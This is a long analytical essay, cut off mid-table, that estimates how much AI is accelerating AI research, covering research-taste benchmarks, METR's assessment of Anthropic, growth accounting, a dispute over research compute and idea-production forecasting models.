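Running eight experiments instead of four multiplies their total value by only 1.56, because the team has already put most of its better ideas first. The expected value would double only if the team chose experiments at random. Ranking the ideas perfectly multiplies the value of four experiments by 1.44 without using more compute. It also saves coding time, because failed ideas use up labour as well as compute, as *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) points out.

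Multiplying the two gains would give a total of 56, but a team that ranks perfectly and runs eight experiments gets only 49, because good ranking matters less when the team will test half its list anyway. The AI Futures Model multiplies the gains, which is therefore most accurate when there are far more ideas than experiments. That may well be the case at Anthropic, which reports that its staff now generate far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

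Automated coding also lengthens the list by adding experiments that used to take too long to program. If the team gains sixteen more ideas with the same spread of values but can still run only four, a perfect ranking now yields 48 instead of 36, while a random choice still yields 14. Some of the benefit of automated coding therefore goes only to teams that can tell which new experiments are good.

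### How much researchers differ

The AI Futures Model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and originally set the top (99.9th-percentile) researcher's at 3.7. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reports that Eli Lifland raised the 3.7 to 4 after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. Brendan Halstead chose 4.35, and Daniel Kokotajlo kept an existing estimate of 4.

An older estimate comes from a survey for *AI 2027*. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research at their company would go if everyone were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median researcher. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing experiments better. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 for the total before they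 saw the answers.

A real company already employs some of the best researchers, so raising everyone to their level would gain it less than a factor of 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that today's mix is halfway between the two imaginary companies in multiplicative terms, which leaves a gain of 2.5 (the square root of 6.25). Taking the square root of the 3.25 for experiment selection gives 1.8. The AI Futures Model implies a much larger gain. It treats a company's taste as the average across its researchers, which is 1.09 with a lognormal distribution and a top value of 3.7. Raising everyone to the top would multiply taste by 3.4. A simple average probably gives the best researchers too little weight, because they also choose what other people work on.

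This is very weak evidence. The respondents were eight friends of the forecasters, and they were imagining companies that nobody has observed. A respondent who thinks of a star colleague may also credit taste with results that came from luck, a strong team or a larger share of the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite differences in salary, which depend on much more than the choice of experiments. They also suggest that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the top humans. On the model's original scale, that is about 16 standard deviations above the best researcher, so data on human researchers can hardly support it.

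### P-Zero's measurement

Forecasters had to guess AI's research taste until October 2026, when *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported P-Zero Research's measurements of part of it. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 chip. The model then reads the agent's report and decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of total time. The eight tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning models.

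Twenty-four human experts, about three per task, used the same coding agent and budgets, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline. A model that needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score the expert reached in 40 has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
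| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout both periods. The newest models thus reach an expert's result much sooner, but get only slightly further in the full 40 hours. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run.

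The results also bear on how far labour can replace compute. With the same chip time for experiments, Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 when set to think briefly and 1.29 at its maximum setting. The intervals overlap, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if thinking more about each experiment saves compute.

The effect of a 2.3 multiplier on a whole company's research speed depends on the formula. If better taste only lets the company get more from its compute, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 on compute turns the multiplier into a research speed-up of 1.45. If better taste also saves the labour of coding unnecessary experiments, the speed-up is the full 2.3, as in the AI Futures Model. If staff already use AI to choose experiments, Greenblatt's researcher speed-up includes the benefit of better choices, so multiplying a gain calculated from it by either number would count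 that benefit twice.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to score, which probably inflates the models' results. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts in the baseline could see their scores, which gave them an advantage. But frontier research often lacks a clear score, so a drop of this size would matter.

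The transcripts show a more specific weakness in Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. A researcher who mistakes noise for progress will waste later experiments trying to build on it.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. This is weak evidence about whether AI can invent, because none of the experts' submissions contained one either. The tasks seem to reward good combinations of known methods, and 72% of the human submissions combined known methods.

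### Choosing the next step and the problem

To test models' research judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments from its own researchers' sessions, recorded between January and March 2026, at which the researcher had taken a detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

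Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these percentages do not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, whereas nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any failure it would have led to stayed hidden. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% are typical of the two kinds of moment, researchers would have to go wrong in more than two thirds of all decisions for the judge to prefer the model's suggestions at least half the time.

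The improvement between models is more informative, since both were tested on the same 129 moments, but with a sample of that size each percentage has a margin of error of more than eight points. A model like this could still be useful for second opinions if the researcher can recognise which opinions to follow.

TasteVal and Anthropic's test both start from a problem that someone else has chosen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) comes closer to testing the choice of problem. It asked models to pick which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred, in 92 comparisons. People often disagree about proposals, so Anthropic focused the benchmark on cases where they agree. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that models still do worse than experts at these comparisons.

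For their own benchmark, Zhong and colleagues had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature published up to 2025, then compared them with the papers researchers published in 2026. On a scale where 100% is how well the 2026 papers matched each other, the proposals reached about 26% for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. The agents often identified the same problems as human researchers but seldom proposed the same concrete approaches.

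An unusual proposal could be better than anything people have published. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having experts review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals fell furthest behind on expected success, and those that resembled no human paper did worst. However, the models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the best current models may do better. The experts also judged only written ideas, whereas TasteVal ran the experiments.

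### Whether the right idea matters most

If progress depends mainly on a few excellent ideas, automating everything else will have a limited effect. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work.

The NanoGPT speedrun offers some support. METR classified the 77 records that contestants set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time 31-fold. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adjusting settings or adopting a new library, cut it about 21-fold. Because the gains multiply, deeper ideas contributed only the remaining factor of about 1.5.

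Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, always alongside a person. They include a faster kernel and changes to the training schedule, and METR rates all four as shallow or moderate. One of the agents also found that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Recent human records are of similar depth, so four cases cannot show that AI's ideas are shallower than people's. We also don't know how much the people guided the agents, how many attempts failed or how much compute the attempts used.

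The 31-fold figure makes invention look less important than it was. Techniques that contestants took from papers and libraries brought a 6.7-fold gain, but somebody had to invent those techniques. The first 20 records mostly caught up with published research and included only one invention, the Muon optimiser, a method for updating a model during training. A third of the later records were inventions. A leading AI company is more like the later contestants, because it has fewer outside advances left to copy. Muon was also used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2, and the contest's timings don't include that benefit.

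Incremental work also needs taste. Anthropic argues that large-scale progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly, but with a fixed supply of chips, someone still has to decide which fix to test. A company can try everything when each test takes minutes and has a clear score, but it has to be selective when a test takes a large share of its compute. There is least evidence about AI's judgement for those larger tests.

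Anthropic also makes a more cautious argument that even if Claude never acquires good taste, people who only set directions can each steer far more work. Suppose setting directions took 5% of researchers' time before AI, and AI now does everything else instantly. By Amdahl's law, researchers become 20 times as fast, and under Greenblatt's formula, research on the same chips speeds up by a factor of about 5.2. This estimate also assumes that people can make 20 times as many decisions in a week without making worse ones.

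## How much of the recent acceleration is due to AI

The estimates so far use the increase in coding speed to predict how much faster research should go. Another approach is to work backwards by measuring how fast AI models are improving, subtracting what extra staff and chips can explain, and attributing the rest to AI. Economists call this growth accounting. Robert Solow used it in 1957 to divide American growth between workers, machines and a large remainder he called technical change.

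### The accounting equation

For AI research, the method needs two formulas like those used earlier:

overall speed-up = *s* × research speed-up + (1 − *s*) × training factor

research speed-up = (AI × staff)<sup>*a*</sup> × compute<sup>1−*a*</sup> × other causes

Here *s* is the share of progress that came from software before the acceleration, and the training factor is how many times faster training runs grow than they used to. "AI" is the researcher speed-up. Staff and compute are measured relative to their old trends projected to today, because only growth above those trends can explain a faster pace. Both were already growing quickly before the acceleration, but further improvements were also becoming harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled to give a steady pace.

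Suppose a company's models improve twice as fast as before, its training runs grow at their usual rate, and software previously supplied two thirds of progress. Research has then sped up by a factor of 2.5. Suppose also that staff numbers are 10% above trend and experiment compute is 50% above trend. With Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, the extra staff contribute a factor of 1.05 and the extra compute a factor of 1.20. The staff figure is generous, because it treats 10% more people as equal to everyone working 10% faster. Dividing 2.5 by both factors leaves 1.98. If AI accounts for all of that, it makes researchers about 3.5 times as fast.

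The factors multiply, so each one's share of the acceleration depends on how it is calculated. AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.98, which is 65% of the total increase. Removing AI while keeping the other factors would lower the pace from 2.5 to 1.26, which is 82% of the increase. Using logarithms gives shares that don't depend on the order in which the factors are added, with 74% for AI, 20% for compute and 6% for staff.

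The remainder also includes the effects of everything nobody measured, such as a lucky discovery, better data or a flaw in the benchmarks. The rate of progress on Epoch AI's index of capabilities nearly doubled in early 2024, when coding agents could not have contributed much, so a doubling alone is weak evidence that AI is responsible.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the acceleration is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. *Anthropic is rapidly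 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR is funded by donations.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The underlying measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

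Including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. It also makes it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, which, as Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at public models could argue. METR could place the unreleased models on the timeline by the date each became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the models itself.

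The estimated speed-up also depends on the shape assumed for the old trend. When Epoch AI tested whether capabilities had accelerated, it compared trends including a single straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several curves. A gradual curve and a sudden change of slope can fit data from a handful of AI models about equally well but imply different speed-ups today.

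When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Mythos Preview's high score looked like six months of progress in two. Months before the assessment, Todd had suggested a related explanation for that score, that Anthropic had lagged on the index and might have caught up. Catching up would make Anthropic's trend steeper than the industry's, even if AI gave its researchers no special help.

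*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party guide, explains that most of the index's benchmarks are too easy for models like Mythos Preview, so these models' scores are less certain. The index's slope also reflects the work that went into a model, not the help that model will give with the next one. If AI's contribution is growing, the index will therefore show it late.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which counts against another of Todd's explanations, an unusually large training run. METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Most of the gain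 must therefore come from AI helping people, which is the kind of gain the researcher speed-up measures.

Outsiders cannot check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors move faster. The removed material covers METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a growth account would need. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Publishing this evidence might therefore not have settled the question.

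Bot Mutiny reports other limits on METR's independence. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions: overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed considerably within seven months.

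| Date | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | "Well short" of a sustained doubling attributable to AI |
| August 2026, public report | Research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August 2026, private version | Best estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, though exceeding 2 "seems plausible" |
| November 2026, stock-market filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |

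The April statement, which Kwa quotes, also said that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. Brinsa's account is the source for the private version of the August report. METR calculated from that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

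Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Whether she is right depends on how one reads the second condition. If it requires only that AI is plausibly the main reason progress has doubled, METR's central estimates meet both conditions. But Anthropic's April statement refers to an "AI-attributable doubling", which suggests that AI's own contribution has to reach a factor of 2. If AI supplies 80% of a doubling, its own factor is only 1.7 to 1.8, depending on whether one splits the acceleration logarithmically or additively. At that share, overall progress would have to be about 2.3 times as fast as before to meet the stricter reading.

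### From a doubling to a tenfold researcher speed-up

Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers must have become to double the pace of progress. Because the growth of training runs has not sped up, Cotra estimates that research must have become 2.5 to 3 times faster, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed-up of the researchers themselves is the square of this figure, or 4 to 9 times.

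Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. A company that makes progress faster also uses up its easier ideas faster, so each month at the new pace requires more labour than the last. Cotra thinks the necessary researcher speed-up might be about 10 after several months.

The researcher speed-up needed to explain the acceleration depends on when AI became its main cause, which METR's public findings leave vague. Kwa puts the growth of compute at threefold a year, which at Greenblatt's exponent multiplies research inputs by 1.64. For a rough calculation, suppose this growth was just enough to hold the old pace steady. Half a year at 2.5 times that pace uses up nine more months' worth of ideas than usual, so research inputs must be another 1.45 times as large. The required speed-up therefore rises from 5.3 at the start to 10.4 after half a year and about 20 after a full year.

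Cotra's estimate is close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say internal models now make them about 12 times as productive. These reports do not strongly support the estimate, because staff have tended to overestimate such gains in the past. The estimate also rests on the assumption that Anthropic's compute grew no faster than before, so it would be too high if the company had also put many more chips than usual into experiments.

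### Tadepalli's objection

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (November 28, 2026), Tadepalli argued that AI probably led Anthropic to buy more chips for research. Researchers who work faster have more ideas ready to test, which makes each chip more valuable to research and gives the company a reason to buy more. Counting this growth in compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

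Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI makes researchers twice as fast, research on the same chips runs 1.46 times as fast, and 1% more compute adds 1.46 times as much research as it did before. If chips cost the same as before, the company should keep adding them until an extra chip is worth only what it used to be, which happens when compute has also doubled. Research is then twice as fast. On a log scale, AI's direct contribution is 55% of that gain and the added compute's is 45%.

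Tadepalli applies this division to METR's 80%, attributing 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% is due to other causes. As long as the price of compute stays the same, the company should increase compute in proportion to researcher speed. This holds for Cobb-Douglas and for any other formula where doubling both inputs doubles research, including CES.

The claim that AI's share is below half is less secure, because it holds only if METR's 80% includes the effect of the extra chips. If METR had already put research compute in the other 20%, Tadepalli's calculation would subtract it twice. And if there were no other causes, AI's share would be 55%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI, says that Tadepalli charitably reads METR as crediting AI with the effect of the extra chips because the chips were useful only once AI had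 arrived.

METR's public findings are compatible with the argument. They rule out faster growth in *training* compute, but chips for experiments are a separate and larger part of research spending. METR also foresaw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. According to Barlark's summary, Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can simply add chips. One employee METR interviewed described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Others said they could test many more ideas at once, which takes compute as well as code.

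The weakest assumption is that chips cost the same however many a company uses. To get more for research, a company must either buy them in a tight market or take them from customers and training runs. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the company will add fewer, and AI's share of the combined contribution will be larger. For that share to reach 80%, the cost of an additional chip has to rise about 2.4-fold each time research compute doubles. (Barlark gives Tadepalli's figure as about 2.5.) In the spring, Todd noted that rental prices for chips had risen 30% in four months, which is far below that rate. However, a chip that could serve paying customers may be worth much more to Anthropic than its rental price.

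Strong complementarity would partly offset the rising cost. According to Barlark, if labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with each doubling. For small changes, this holds only if σ is about 0.4 or lower. If σ were 0.7, the value for manufacturing, AI's share would be 81%.

Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips. For AI to account for 80% of the acceleration, the logarithm of Anthropic's research compute would have to have grown by less than a third as much as the formula recommends. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe a year into the acceleration, because leading companies pay close attention to how they allocate compute. OpenAI reassigned chips within a week in August, which supports him on the speed of reallocation, though buying new chips takes much longer.

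METR's figure would also hold if labour's exponent were higher. If labour and compute grow at the same rate and nothing else contributes, AI's share equals labour's exponent, which would therefore have to be 0.8. But company accounts suggest a lower exponent. Labour made up at most 41% of Anthropic's research spending in 2025, and an exponent of 0.41 would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from 44% to 33%.

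None of this shows that Anthropic's research compute rose above its old trend. If the overall speed-up is 2 and other causes supply 20% of the research speed-up on a log scale, Tadepalli's account requires researcher speed and research compute to each be about 2.1 times what the old trend would have given. If research compute had been tripling every year, it would have had to grow about sixfold instead.

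Anthropic's total spending makes that conceivable, since the company spent more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year. But this spending includes the chips that serve customers, and Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast. A surge in the third quarter also came too late to explain much of the progress between October 2025 and the spring.

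Anthropic has the data to settle this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposes to publish three measures regularly, including how it allocates compute, and gives a first snapshot. Growth accounting needs the change in allocation since before October 2025, which a single snapshot doesn't show. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment.

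### Whether AI should get credit for the extra chips

If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic added chips because AI had made its researchers faster, one could say that AI caused the whole gain, since the company would not have bought those chips without it. Growth economists disagree in the same way about machines that firms buy because technology has improved. Some attribute the resulting growth to investment, while others attribute it to technology.

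The choice depends on what one wants to know. The following table uses Tadepalli's account of a doubling, in which researcher speed and research compute are each 2.1 times the old trend and other causes contribute a factor of 1.2.

| Hypothetical change | Research speed-up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| AI tools disappear, but the extra chips stay | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| AI never helped, so Anthropic never added the chips | 1.2 | 1.1 |
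| AI tools stay, but research compute returns to its old trend | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The third row measures how much AI has changed the pace of progress, and there AI is responsible for almost all of the acceleration. By that measure, METR's 80% is reasonable, or even low. The last row is the relevant one for deciding whether to limit research compute, because it shows that a limit would remove about half of the acceleration. Tadepalli therefore argues that his account favours regulations that restrict research compute. Policymakers who took METR's 80% to mean that compute hardly mattered would overlook a limit that could work.

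Anthropic's threshold is closer to Tadepalli's way of counting, because its second condition contrasts automation with acceleration in compute. But the condition requires only that the acceleration be *plausibly* attributable to automation. The same events at a company could meet the condition on METR's account and fail it on Tadepalli's.

Crediting AI with the chips also requires that Anthropic added them because AI was helping with research, but it had other reasons to add them. In the spring, Todd estimated that its revenue was growing about tenfold a year, which gave it the money to expand every use of compute. Chips it would have bought anyway count as compute under either way of counting, so the third row probably gives AI too much credit.

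### What the dispute implies for the exponents

The two accounts imply very different gains for an individual researcher. The next table covers METR's range of overall speed-ups. It uses Greenblatt's exponents, leaves out diminishing returns, and assumes that AI and any extra compute explain the whole acceleration.

| Overall speed-up | Researcher speed-up if research compute rose in step | Researcher speed-up if research compute stayed on trend |
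|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 2.9 | 3.9 | 11.6 |

For a doubling, the middle column gives 2.5, which matches Kwa's central estimate. He based that estimate on Anthropic's code output and used no data on its models' capabilities. The match supports Tadepalli, since the alternative requires researchers to be more than five times as fast. The support is limited because Kwa's estimate covers only coding agents and uses data from before Anthropic's latest models. AI's help with other work could have raised the true figure well above 2.5 by October.

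If research compute stayed on trend, the measured acceleration gives an estimate of labour's exponent. If researchers are 12 times as fast, as staff report, a research speed-up of 2.5 implies an exponent of 0.37. Dividing the 12 by 1.5, the overestimate found in METR's first trial, gives 0.44. Allowing for half a year of diminishing returns, as in the calculation above, raises the exponent for the uncorrected 12 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 in Cotra's calculation. If researchers are only 2.5 times as fast, which is Kwa's figure, the exponent would have to be 1, meaning that compute makes no difference to research. So if Kwa's figure is right, something other than faster coding must have contributed to the acceleration.

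These figures also cast doubt on Anthropic's April estimate that doubling its pace would take an uplift of about 40. That estimate implies a labour exponent of 0.25, at which making researchers 12 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.6 times as fast. If METR's estimate of a doubling is right, either labour matters more than Anthropic's calculation implied or extra compute contributed to the doubling.

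In Tadepalli's account, however, the acceleration provides no evidence about the exponents. When researcher speed and research compute both reach 2.5 times their old trend, research goes 2.5 times as fast whether labour's exponent is 0.3 or 0.7. Estimating how much each input matters requires a period in which the two grew at different rates.

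## From faster research to forecasts of AI progress

A research speed-up describes the pace of research at one moment. Forecasting progress over several years also requires modelling how quickly research gets harder as the easier improvements run out.

### Why a speed-up fades

Growth economists describe this with an idea-production equation, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995. For AI software it is

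yearly improvement in *A* = θ × *A*<sup>φ</sup> × *F*<sup>λ</sup>

- *A* is the quality of the software, measured by how efficiently it uses compute.
- *F* is research effort, which combines labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas or CES formula.
- θ is a constant that sets the scale.
- φ measures how past progress affects further progress.
- λ measures how well research effort adds up when people work in parallel.

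Figures such as "tenfold a year" are proportional, so it helps to divide both sides by *A*:

proportional growth of *A* = θ × *F*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>, where β = 1 − φ

If β is 0, doubling research effort (with λ at 1) permanently doubles the growth rate. A β above 0 means that ideas get harder to find, so effort has to keep growing to keep the growth rate constant.

Suppose a company has to double its effort every year to keep its software improving at a steady rate. If AI doubles that effort once, and the effort then keeps doubling every year, the company always has the effort it would otherwise have had a year later. Its software can therefore never get more than a year ahead of where it would have been without AI.

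| Years after AI doubles effort | Pace, λ = 1 | Lead in years, λ = 1 | Pace, λ = 0.5 | Lead in years, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.17 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.69 |
| Eventually | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To keep progress at twice the old pace, effort would have to quadruple every year instead of doubling, so AI's own contribution would have to double every year. A permanent doubling of effort gives a lead that depends on how fast effort was already growing. If inputs that grow 1.64-fold a year are enough to hold the pace, as in the last section's rough calculation, the lead is about 1.4 years.

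The columns where λ = 0.5 add a penalty for parallel work, which applies to adding people or agents but not to making them faster. Twice as many researchers then do only 1.41 times as much useful work. The eventual lead is the same, but after one year the company has gained four months instead of seven.

### Returns to software research

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort and write it as *r*. Permanently doubling effort eventually makes software 2<sup>*r*</sup> times as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

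The ratio *r* matters most if AI does all the research itself. Better software then lets the same chips do more research, so effort grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *F* with *A* in the equation makes growth proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>, so each improvement speeds up the next if *r* is above 1, and progress slows down if it is below 1.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates *r* for several kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each new version improves its play. Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent computing time and compared them with the number of tests the developers ran. This gave an *r* of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which does not rule out values above 1.

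The median estimates of *r* were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and programs that solve logic problems. No estimate was significantly different from 1, and each relied on a single average growth rate. The same method gives a much lower *r*, about 0.25, for the whole American economy.

With λ at 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 15% longer than the last if *r* is 0.83, and 11% less time if *r* is 1.2. The chess estimate alone is uncertain enough to allow for either slowing or accelerating progress.

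The chess estimate also uses tests as its input, and tests need compute as well as labour. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers would not double the number of tests. In a Cobb-Douglas model with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour, *r* would have to exceed 1.8 for progress to accelerate. This threshold is lower if better software also lets each chip run more useful experiments, as Davidson argues. Epoch AI itself warns that software has historically improved about as fast as hardware, which may mean that software progress depends on hardware.

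Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the growth rates of AI software and the research effort behind it. When both rates are steady, *r* is the first divided by the second. The paper finds that software probably grows faster, which would allow AI that fully automates research to improve dramatically within months.

Outsiders know only roughly how fast software efficiency is growing. Epoch AI's 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. If research effort triples every year, that interval implies an *r* between 0.6 and 3.6. Forethought also expects progress to slow because each new generation of AI could take months to train.

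### The AI Futures Model step by step

Automated coding does not close this loop by itself, because people still do the rest of the research. The AI Futures Project's model traces how gains in coding pass through the other steps. As effective compute grows, AI can do a rising share of coding tasks, and the model then calculates:

1. *Coding labour* from a CES formula over all coding tasks, with ρ = −2. This is an elasticity of one third, so plentiful work on some tasks makes up poorly for a shortage on others.
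2. *Coding speed* = coding labour<sup>0.5</sup>. The exponent is the penalty for parallel work.
3. *Experiment throughput* from a CES formula that combines coding speed with compute<sup>0.65</sup>, with ρ = −0.155. This makes them slight complements, with an elasticity of about 0.87.
4. *Research effort* = throughput × research taste.
5. *Growth in software efficiency* = research effort / efficiency<sup>β</sup>, up to a constant.

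Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more coding tasks, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose agents can do half of all coding tasks in unlimited quantities. The coders move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice the labour. By the model's formula, coding labour rises to 2<sup>1.5</sup> (about 2.8) times its old level. The square root of that is about 1.7, so the agents help as much as making every coder 1.7 times as fast.

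The gain in research speed then depends on how much weight compute has. The forecasters' 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the present pace. The next table uses the geometric midpoint, 20, which gives compute a weight of 0.63, and holds chips and research taste fixed.

| Share of coding tasks AI can do | Coding labour | Coding speed | Research effort |
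|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 32 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 32 | 2.9 |
| All, without limit | No limit | No limit | 20 |

In this model, even AI that does 99% of coding tasks only triples research effort, less than the fivefold gain that *AI 2027* assumed for its superhuman coder. The exponents also make it harder to speed up research by spending more. Doubling both coding labour and chips raises throughput about 1.5-fold, whereas the simpler formulas used earlier would double it.

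The effect of faster coding on research effort depends heavily on the limit for unlimited coding labour. If coding becomes 20 times as fast, research effort rises 1.3-fold with a limit of 2, 2.6-fold with a limit of 20, and 4.5-fold with a limit of 201.

### Which numbers come from data

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December post that launched the model, says that only some of the model's parameters have an empirical basis and the rest are "intuitive guesses". The empirical inputs include past growth in compute and METR's measurements of AI's *time horizon*, the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The forecasters also used data on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human performance at other skills to estimate how fast its research taste will improve.

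They had much less evidence for the throughput formula and relied on hypothetical questions, such as how fast research would go with ten times the compute or unlimited coders. The −2 and the 0.5 are defaults that a user can change. The closest measurement to the −2 is the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues fitted to GitHub data, but it relates stages of software production to human effort, not coding tasks to each other.

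The original model also required an estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether one month was enough or whether it would take 100 years. The shape of the time-horizon trend is equally uncertain. Changing the one setting that controls whether each doubling is easier than the last can move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests that rough estimates of AI's uplift would narrow the range of forecasts more than time horizons can. Its model treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it covers the time until AI automates research but not how quickly AI would improve afterwards.

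### Why the forecast moved back five years

With median parameters, the group's earlier model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The December 2025 model put it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the difference roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
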